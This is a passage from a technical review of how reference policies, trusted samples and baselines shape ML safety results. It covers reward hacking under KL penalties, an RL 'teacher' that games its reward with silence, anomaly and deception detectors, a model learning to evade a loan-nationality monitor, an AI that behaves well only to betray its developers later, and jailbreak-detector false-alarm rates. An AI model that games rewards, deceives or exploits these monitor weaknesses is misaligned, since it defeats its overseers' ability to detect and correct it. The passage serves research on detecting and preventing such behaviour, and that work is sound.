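| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every setting. The action penalty prevented most of the damage but barely changed the pandemic result and left the insulin policy slightly below its base. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference for insulin and tomatoes. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. With a KL penalty on occupancy, the insulin score was −48.9, almost the same as with χ². The best pandemic score, −10.24, also came from a KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of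 each penalty by the true reward it produced, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

### Later work on weak bases and unknown true rewards

Staying close to the reference policy helps little if that policy is poor. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare new policies with the reference instead of constraining them to stay near it. Their method trains a policy on the proxy reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and the reference's, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process. They prove that once the policy stops changing, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference, and so isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. The proof assumes error-free preferences over every relevant pair of behaviours.

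In experiments with simulated, noisy preferences, the method beat its reference policy in all four settings (traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomatoes), and it beat training with a divergence penalty. Replacing the reference with a randomly initialised policy left performance largely unchanged. The theorem can't explain this success, since it guarantees only that the method does no worse than the reference, and a random policy performs poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that their method depends on which situations the reference visits, not how well it performs there.

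Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the reference as a restraint but consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same units as before, their guarantee is

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the new formula gives 0.46, compared with 0.375 from the earlier bound. The new formula gives the exact worst case for a given correlation, so only more information about the true reward could improve it.

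The correlation places no limit on the true reward in situations that the reference policy never enters, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with the original occupancy method sometimes entered such situations. The method estimates the divergence with a second neural network, which had received too little training to detect them. Training that network more thoroughly made these visits much rarer. Liu and colleagues left out the runs that entered such situations when they calculated worst-case scores, and reported separately how much time policies spent there, so a good worst-case score doesn't cover the behaviour for which the theory has no guarantee.

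Both methods need the correlation r, but calculating it requires the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values of r in each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet.

### When the base only imitates a trusted person

In RLHF, the reference policy is a language model that learned largely by imitating human text, and nobody can write down the probabilities of people's actions. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can stay close to such an imitator without staying close to the people being imitated.

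Distances on a map obey the triangle inequality: two towns that are each within a kilometre of a third are within two kilometres of each other. KL divergence doesn't obey it. Suppose a trusted clerk never deletes a customer's file, an imitator of the clerk deletes one 1% of the time, and a newly trained model behaves exactly like the imitator. Then

KL(clerk ‖ imitator) = −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01, and KL(model ‖ imitator) = 0

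KL(model ‖ clerk) = ∞

The last value is infinite because the model sometimes takes actions that the clerk never takes. Training an imitator on the clerk's records makes KL(clerk ‖ imitator) small, but this hardly penalises the imitator for adding a rare action of its own, which further training can amplify. A model with a KL divergence of about 4.6 from the imitator can delete a file every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the imitator as its base could delete one up to 10% of the time.

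Using total variation distance, another common measure, would weaken the guarantee further. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Even if the model were compared directly with the clerk, a limit of 0.05 would let the model delete files 5% of the time, whereas any finite limit on KL(model ‖ clerk) would forbid it.

### Unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator assigns every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It updates these weights by Bayes's rule as it observes more of the person's actions, and it predicts the next action with the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

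According to the theorem, when something happens for the first time in the agent's history, some policy can then score close to the maximum while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator below a fixed limit. This limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the scoring rule and the target score, but not on what the person would have done or how long the agent continues to act.

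The proof pairs each program with a twin that behaves exactly like the original until the event occurs, and then pursues the highest score. The twin's description is Δ bits longer. Before the event, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other, and the twin keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. An agent that acts as the twins predict therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total. If Δ is 20, the twins have about a millionth of the weight, and the agent needs a KL budget of about 14 nats (natural-log units). The budget it needs does not grow with the time it spends acting on the new policy.

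More data on the person's behaviour helps very little. As simple events happen for the first time, the simplest unprecedented event still to come takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

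This is dangerous only if near-maximal scores are bad, for example because the surest way to get them is to seize control of the reward, and if the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. The theorem shows only that a moderate KL limit wouldn't prevent the agent from using it.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and this score was the reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent's total KL divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

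The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then replied with silence too, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. The first few empty lines used up most of the agent's allowed divergence from Mixtral. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of cases and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

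A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a pattern that occurs once in about 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. They infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, although they did not measure the teachers' probabilities directly. Longer episodes with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty lines were about as frequent as in shorter episodes when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

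The experiment supports part of the theory. The imitator gave some probability to silence, a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and training led the agent to adopt it. But the agent adopted silence from the start rather than after an unprecedented event. The theorem's argument also requires the behaviour to be simple because it earns a high reward, which isn't true of silence. The evidence comes from only six runs, as a seventh was excluded because it had learned too little.

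Trained language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions exactly. Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, and a neural network doesn't keep an explicit list of programs with a guaranteed minimum weight for each twin. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone who builds increasingly careful systems. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. That makes the theorem relevant to trained models, but its numerical limit doesn't carry over. The clerk example needs none of these assumptions and applies to any imitator that gives some probability to an action the person would never take, as standard language models do.

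### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy is to change the base. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses about the person that have enough weight, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses about the clerk remain:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Equal-weight average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
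| Reply | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Forward | 30% | 38% | 34% | 30% |
| Delete | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

If the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A model's KL divergence from this imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and colleagues can make the chance of discarding the correct hypothesis as small as they like by keeping more hypotheses. But a larger set disagrees more, and the imitator asks a person for help with whatever probability it has not assigned to actions. An earlier theorem shows that these requests become rare over time.

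This guarantee is again relative to a person, and that person must be someone who would never do the harmful thing. It may also prevent a model from using good strategies that no person would think of. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for a large language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the list of hypotheses, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same hypothesis.

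## How a trusted sample defines what counts as an anomaly

Anomaly detection also starts from behaviour that somebody already trusts. Most detectors follow five steps, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* illustrates:

1. Collect a trusted set. In that study it was easy questions that the model had learned to answer correctly.
2. Turn each case into a few numbers, called features. At every layer, a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) estimated the right answer, and these estimates were the features.
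3. Fit a description of the trusted features, such as their mean and covariance.
4. Score each new case by how badly it fits the description, for example by its Mahalanobis distance.
5. Choose a threshold above which a score raises an alarm.

With a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a value and the trusted set's mean. If the trusted values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new value of 4 is four standard deviations from the mean. If their standard deviation is 4 instead, the same value is only one standard deviation away. If the trusted values are normally distributed, a value at least that far from the mean occurs about once in 16,000 cases in the first set and about once in three in the second.

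When a detector uses several features, the trusted set also determines which combinations of values are anomalous. Suppose a detector measures a model's confidence and the length of its answer, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are uncorrelated in the trusted set, answers at (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 2.8 from the centre. If their correlation is 0.9, the distance falls to 2.1 for (2, 2) and rises to 8.9 for (2, −2), because confident answers in the trusted set tend to be long.

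The trusted sample can also be described by something other than a mean and a covariance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues slightly change the model's weights many times and check whether its loss on the new case rises and falls together with its loss on trusted examples. For image classifiers, they average these correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since the loss on a normal picture of an aeroplane only has to correlate with the loss on trusted pictures of aeroplanes.

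### Why "low probability" needs a second reference

Many detectors estimate a probability density from the trusted sample and flag cases where the density is low. But density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it depends on how the analyst measures the cases.

Suppose a workshop cuts square tiles whose side x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. Measured by side, every tile is equally typical. Measured by area, y = x², the smallest tiles have the highest density:

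| Side (m) | Share of tiles | Area (m²) | Average density by side | Average density by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | 0 to 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10% | 0.81 to 1 | 1 | 0.53 |

If a detector flags the 5% of tiles with the lowest density by area, it flags tiles with sides above 0.95 metres. If it used density by the square root of the side instead, it would flag tiles with sides below 0.05 metres. Side, area and the square root of the side all contain the same information about a tile.

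The Mahalanobis distance has a milder form of this problem. Changing the units doesn't affect it, but squaring a feature does. If tiles are measured by side length, the smallest and largest possible tiles are both 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, but if they are measured by area, the smallest is 1.1 standard deviations away and the largest is 2.2.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a change of coordinates can make density give any ranking. If a density p is positive everywhere on a convex region, and s is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, then some continuous, reversible change of coordinates gives every point x a new density of s(x). The proof stretches one coordinate by a factor of p(x)/s(x) at each point, which divides the density p(x) by the same factor and leaves s(x).

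The result holds even if the detector knows the true density exactly, so more data or a better model can't remove the problem. A common alternative, the typicality test, flags cases whose log density is far from the average, whether high or low. It also fails, because some change of coordinates makes the density uniform, and every case is then equally typical. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, with two or more features, fixing the shape of the overall distribution doesn't help, because a change of coordinates can leave that distribution unchanged and still swap the densities of a normal case and an anomaly.

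Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody chooses coordinates to fool a detector, but they point out that cameras, image formats and learned features all transform the data in ways that few analysts examine. The theorem shows that low density alone is not a sufficient reason to call something an anomaly, though it leaves open whether a given set of features works well. Text has a related problem, because someone has to decide whether "yes" and "Yes." count as one output or two before adding up probabilities.

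### Likelihood ratios and the background model

One remedy is to divide the density by a second density, q, called the background:

score(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A change of coordinates multiplies p and q by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. If the background for the tiles is a uniform distribution of areas, the ratio is 1/(2x) whether the analyst measures sides or areas. Using density alone is equivalent to using this ratio with a background that is uniform in the chosen coordinates, so a density-based detector already has a second reference. Le Lan and Dinh prefer the explicit ratio for that reason, but they note that the background is in effect a guess about how anomalies are distributed.

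Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) show how much a background can matter in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a model to estimate the probability of small pictures of clothes, then tested whether it assigned lower probability to handwritten digits. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a random anomaly is rated more anomalous than a random normal case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.091, meaning it usually assigned higher probability to the digits than to the clothes. This was mainly because the digits contain more black pixels, which are easy to predict.

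Ren and colleagues then trained a second model on the same images of clothes after replacing some of the pixels at random. This destroyed the shapes but kept general properties such as the amount of black. Dividing the first model's probability by the second's raised the AUROC to 0.996. On DNA from newly discovered bacteria, the same method raised it from 0.626 to 0.755.

The background model has its own settings, including the share of pixels to replace. Ren and colleagues tuned these settings on anomalies that were not in the test. They used pictures of letters for the first task and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the second, whose test bacteria were discovered later. Even so, the detector benefited from a sample of what anomalies might look like. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) adds that the two models must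 capture the background equally well.

A likelihood ratio doesn't always detect anomalies better than plain likelihood. *Resultant* (2024) shows that the ratio widens the average gap between normal cases and anomalies only if the background model assigns higher probability to the anomalies, as it did with the digits. If the anomalies had been detailed images with few black pixels, dividing by the background likelihood could have made them harder to detect.

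*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several other methods as likelihood ratios that use a stand-in for the unknown distribution of anomalies. One stand-in is a set of real outlier images, and another is a file compressor, which implicitly treats short files as probable. These detectors may therefore disagree because they make different assumptions about anomalies, rather than because they model the trusted set incorrectly.

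### Anomalous reasons

The density and likelihood-ratio detectors described above look for unusual inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed, instead looks for outputs that a model produces for different reasons than it does on the trusted set. A model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary-looking one abnormally. The detectors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* and in the work of Lyons Keenan and colleagues are attempts at mechanistic anomaly detection, based on how the model processes each case.

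ARC tentatively proposes a deliberately cautious detector. Suppose that in the trusted set a diamond appears safe on camera for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stops the thief (9%), or someone has tampered with the camera (1%). The analyst can't tell which reasons are bad, but believes that bad ones account for at most 2% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 98% of cases might then be the full set of good ones, and the detector raises an alarm if any of these sets fails to explain the new case. It therefore flags tampering, because the other two reasons cover 99% of cases, but doesn't flag a guard stopping a thief, because without that reason the others cover only 91%.

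A narrower trusted set changes the second result. If thefts are so rare that the guard accounts for only 1% of the result and tampering for 0.1%, an explanation that leaves out the guard still covers 99%, and the detector flags the guard's success as well as the tampering. ARC regards this as a serious problem, because a capable system may protect the diamond in a way that never occurred in the trusted set. Broadening the set carries the opposite risk. If the analyst adds cases from daily operation and tampering makes up 3% of the result, an explanation that leaves it out covers only 97%, which is too little for the detector to flag tampering, so it passes as normal.

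In the forum post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher is pessimistic about both risks. If a robber attacks with tiny robots and the AI shoots them down with its own, the diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. The researcher expects false alarms even when a robber brings an unfamiliar drill, while colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. A trusted set diverse enough to prevent these alarms probably includes some misbehaviour. The researcher also points out that an AI that behaves well only to gain power, and later betrays its developers to gain power, has in a sense acted for the same reason throughout.

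ARC has suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a guard stops a thief, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is safe. When a thief tampers with both, the two normal readings have separate causes. A detector could accept new reasons for normal readings if they work by keeping the diamond safe, and reject reasons that don't depend on the diamond being safe. The former researcher objects that an honest AI might have to defend each sensor separately against a thief's tampering, which would look like the separate causes that tampering produces.

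Another option is to replace the trusted set with a trusted model that is safe but slow. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. This definition is clear, but according to the post, checking it without running the slow model every time is unlikely to work.

For deception, it is hard to decide which examples belong in a trusted set. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or as strategically deceptive. In one case they discuss, a monitor penalised a model for mentioning loan applicants' nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more critically without mentioning it. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired the habit without a plan.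 A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe, which can make a false statement an honest mistake.

Detectors have done well on some models with planted behaviour, but their performance there is usually measured by AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* warns that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the trusted set contains only easy questions and the detector should also accept honest answers to hard ones.

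### What a false-alarm rate refers to

To set a threshold, a developer scores a sample of harmless cases and picks the value that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, exceeds. This calibration sample is another reference, and it may differ from the trusted set. The 1% rate holds for new harmless cases only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. For example, if harmless scores in the calibration sample are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 1% threshold is 2.33. If the standard deviation rises to 2 in use, about 12% of harmless cases exceed that threshold.

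The threshold of a deception probe also depends on a trusted sample. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations as it stated simple facts under instructions to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns from examples of both kinds, so it isn't strictly an anomaly detector. They set its threshold to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes sometimes react to completely honest replies and often flag fiction and role-play. The probe could therefore give far more than 1% false alarms on a service for novelists.

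Recalibration can't repair a probe that ranks cases wrongly. On one set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie, Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe tended to score lies as more honest than honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.374. Training the probe on instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, although they picked those instructions after seeing the results. Across 2,000 probes on one model, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts used with them explained 2.5%.

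Even when a probe ranks cases well, the share it catches can change sharply with the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false reports by AI agents on multi-turn tasks, using neutral turns to set the probe's thresholds. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. The false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a harmless run of 20 turns would have an 18% chance of at least one alarm at the 1% setting.

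*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how the false-alarm rate of jailbreak detectors changes with the prompts the detectors receive. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The paper set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, then applied that threshold to harmless prompts from real users. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates across four language models.

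| Detector | What it examines | False alarms on real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | activations, compared with 1,600 reference prompts | 11.6% to 27.2% |
| Linear probe | activations | 12.4% to 19.8% |
| GradSafe | gradients, compared with safe and unsafe examples | 7.8% to 30.4% |
| HiddenDetect | activations | 2.6% to 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | how unpredictable the text is | 12.2% to 17.4% |

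The calibration sample had only 200 prompts, so chance could push a rate up to about 9%, but most of the results exceed that. MTK did better with equally small samples of real users' prompts, which suggests that the main problem was the kind of prompt. For MTK and the linear probe, the curated collection had also supplied some of the harmless reference examples. Prompts similar to those examples therefore received unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for other prompts.

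Recalibrating MTK on real users' prompts brought its false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama-2 its average detection rate across twelve jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the detector's apparent success had depended on a threshold that would also have flagged many harmless prompts.

MTK's reference prompts affect its scores as well as its threshold, and including examples of a known threat does not always improve detection, even of that threat. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts that resembled one family of jailbreaks, then recalibrated. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both, from 43.8% to 32.4% for the targeted family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others.

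The right threshold can also depend on the type of task and the length of the prompt. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for hidden triggers in a model by measuring how often the model accepts text proposed by a second model. Normal acceptance rates are higher for structured tasks than for open-ended summaries, so a threshold set on one can be wrong for the other. The acceptance rate is still informative on summaries, with an AUROC of 0.874. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that one common type of probe raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Basing the score on the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average helped, but reliable performance across different kinds of traffic also required more varied training data.

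*SpecGuard* recommends calibrating on representative traffic from the service that will use the detector. That traffic may include undetected attacks, so the dilemma about broad trusted sets applies here too. Suppose 2% of the traffic is attacks, and these receive the highest scores. A threshold that only the top 1% of cases exceed then misses half the attacks and raises no false alarms.

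## Experiments that change the baseline or the counterfactual and keep the model fixed

The formulas and small examples above show that changing the reference can change the result, but they can't show how often this happens in trained networks or how much it matters. To find out, researchers run the same analysis on the same model with several references. The result sometimes changes only in size, as when an effect halves but the same components still stand out, and sometimes in kind, as when an attribution changes sign.

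### Image baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) is an early paper that compares baselines for Integrated Gradients. It applies the method to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, with six kinds of baseline: a single colour such as black, a blurred copy of the photograph, two kinds of random noise, random training images, and an image in which every pixel is as far as possible from its original value.

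With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale in an image received no attribution, because pixels that match the baseline receive none. Changing the baseline's colour moved the gap to a different part of the image, so the same region can look important or irrelevant depending on the baseline.

The alternatives have other weaknesses. A baseline that sets each pixel to the value farthest from the original leaves no pixel out, but it contains a lot of information about the original photograph, so it hardly represents absence. A blurred copy gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. A random baseline may match the original at some pixels, which then get no credit, although averaging over many random images removes most of this effect.

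To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how fast the score for the right class fell. The training-image and uniform-noise baselines did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. As in the tests of FRInGe, the ranking depends partly on how the test removes pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

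### Baselines on the decision boundary

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend a baseline on the model's decision boundary. For a model that chooses between two classes, this is a point that the model gives a 50% probability of belonging to each. The baseline should also resemble the data and be the closest such point to the input. A straight path from a more distant baseline may cross the boundary several times, and the attributions then mix gradients from different parts of the boundary.

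In an artificial data set with two features, a baseline on the decision boundary and among the data gave both features positive attributions, while a baseline outside the data gave a mixture of signs. The recommended baseline also gave only positive attributions on 2,500 simulated brain images, in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information about the class, while a random baseline gave some negative ones.

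Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution, which is a qualitative change, even when both baselines lie on the decision boundary. Suppose a model adds two features and converts the sum into a probability with a logistic function, so that a sum of zero gives 50%. The input (3, −1) gives 88%, and the attributions must divide the 0.38 increase over the baseline between the two features.

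| Baseline | Output at baseline | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2), the nearest point on the boundary | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| (0, 0), also on the boundary | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.19 |

The second feature is higher than its value in the first baseline and lower than its value in the second baseline, so its attribution is positive with one baseline and negative with the other.

The example also shows why positive attributions are weak evidence for the recommended baseline. The shortest path from a straight boundary to the input follows the direction in which the output rises fastest, so each feature changes in the direction that raises the output and gets a positive attribution. Morasso and colleagues intend this, and they suggest looking separately at the gradients and at the differences from the baseline to see which way each feature pushes the prediction. But because the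 rule for choosing the baseline makes every attribution positive, the positive signs don't prove that the attributions are accurate. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Integrated Gradients on synthetic data.

### Baselines for language models

For text, a common baseline sets all the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens) to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues did. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that Integrated Gradients with this baseline gave too much weight to early tokens in a language model's prompt and obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most for the meaning. A related method that uses gradients only at the real input avoided this problem. The paper attributes the problem to very large gradients near the zero end of the path from baseline to input, where the inputs are unlike any text. These gradients dominate the total. Sarpong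 and Commey describe the same weakness for zero baselines in general. But the comparison in *Jacobian Scopes* changes the attribution method as well as the baseline, so it can't isolate the baseline's effect.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for a model that saw mask tokens in place of real ones throughout training and learned to treat them as missing information. The paper argues that models trained only to predict the next token have not learned to treat mask tokens, zeros or padding tokens this way. The best baseline may therefore depend on the model's training.

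*LIG* (2026) varies the baseline more directly. It divides an attention head's output at one position among the tokens that contributed to it. With a zero baseline, the token at that position can receive a share like any other, but if the baseline is that token's own vector, its share is always zero. *LIG* replaces that zero share with a rescaled version of the token's share under the zero baseline. Suppose that under the zero baseline this token gets 0.4 and the others get 0.6 in total, and that under the second baseline the others get 0.3 in total. The token's share is then 0.4 · (0.3 / 0.6) = 0.2, which depends on both baselines.

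### Noise and swapped tokens

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of disrupting a prompt before restoring the original activations. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, and the other swaps those tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

They first looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using 145 pairs of prompts and restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who had also used noise. With swapped tokens, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across several window sizes.

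This is a change in size, but it is large enough to affect the conclusion. A researcher who saw only the results with swapped tokens would have little reason to say that the model recalls facts around layer 16. But Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the more concentrated result.

Zhang and Nanda's second test used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had previously identified the attention heads involved. Zhang and Nanda disrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, either by adding noise or by swapping the name, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct answer, noise and swapping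 each detected six of the 13 heads in the main groups, but not the same six.

When Zhang and Nanda used noise, an early head that detects when a name has occurred twice seemed to make the model worse at the task. When they swapped tokens instead, they saw no such effect. Wang and colleagues had already shown that this head helps, so there is outside evidence that noise gave the wrong sign here.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the model's normal mechanism as well as removing the name. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a token swap, they keep this pattern with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovers the full preference for the right name after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete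 recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible, though they call this evidence tentative.

The effect of the reference also depends on the measure. Two heads in the circuit work against the right answer. After a swap, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and one of these heads caused a drop of only 0.022. With noise, the average probability was 0.13, so it could fall further, and both heads passed the threshold. The logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, has no lower bound. With that measure, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads after a swap as well.

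Zhang and Nanda's results also depended on which words they changed. When they disrupted the second "John", they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they disrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three, whether it used noise or random names. They suggest that patching traces the right name or its position when the second "John" is disrupted, but only the names themselves when the first "John" and "Mary" are.

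### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept Wang and colleagues' circuit fixed and changed the way of testing it. A typical pair of sentences is:

- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
- Counterfactual: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

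The counterfactual has three different names, so it has no right answer. Values from such sentences replace everything outside the circuit, and the score is the share of the full model's preference for the right name that remains:

score = 100 · (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference)

A score of 100% means that the circuit favors "Mary" over "John" as strongly as the full model does. Above 100%, it favors "Mary" more strongly than the full model does, and below 0% it favors "John". Wang and colleagues obtained 87% by replacing whole components with mean values, using about seven counterfactual sentences for each sentence template, and distinguishing between positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

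| Change in the test | Does it concern the reference? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| values from one counterfactual sentence instead of a mean | yes | lower |
| more sentences in the mean | yes, but only how well the sample represents it | higher |
| replacing connections between components instead of whole components | no | higher |
| replacing values at every position instead of only those outside the circuit | no | lower |
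| calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging | no | higher |

The first two results are consistent because using a single counterfactual sentence is the same as taking a mean over one sentence, and the score rises as the number of sentences grows. A single sentence inserts three specific wrong names, which may cause errors in later layers, but in a larger sample the names tend to average out. Miller and colleagues found a statistically clear difference between resampling and mean ablation when they replaced whole components, but not when they replaced connections.

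The other changes don't affect what the circuit is compared with, but they can matter just as much. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. With the second method, a few sentences on which the full model has almost no preference can dominate the score, and Miller and colleagues found some with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on average but not on many individual sentences.

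The setting that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis used connections and specific positions. Its median score was well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Miller and colleagues believe that Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had started with another setting. But this experiment tested only an existing circuit, so it doesn't show which circuit they would have found.

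*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even larger change. It gives language models extra training to concentrate a behaviour in few connections, then tests the resulting circuits by replacing the values of all other connections with values from counterfactual prompts. On a task about completing Python documentation, switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B to zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits in models without the extra training were similarly sensitive when the test removed a comparable share of their connections. This suggests that the choice of replacement matters more as a circuit gets smaller, because the test then replaces more of the network.

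### Findings that survive a change of reference

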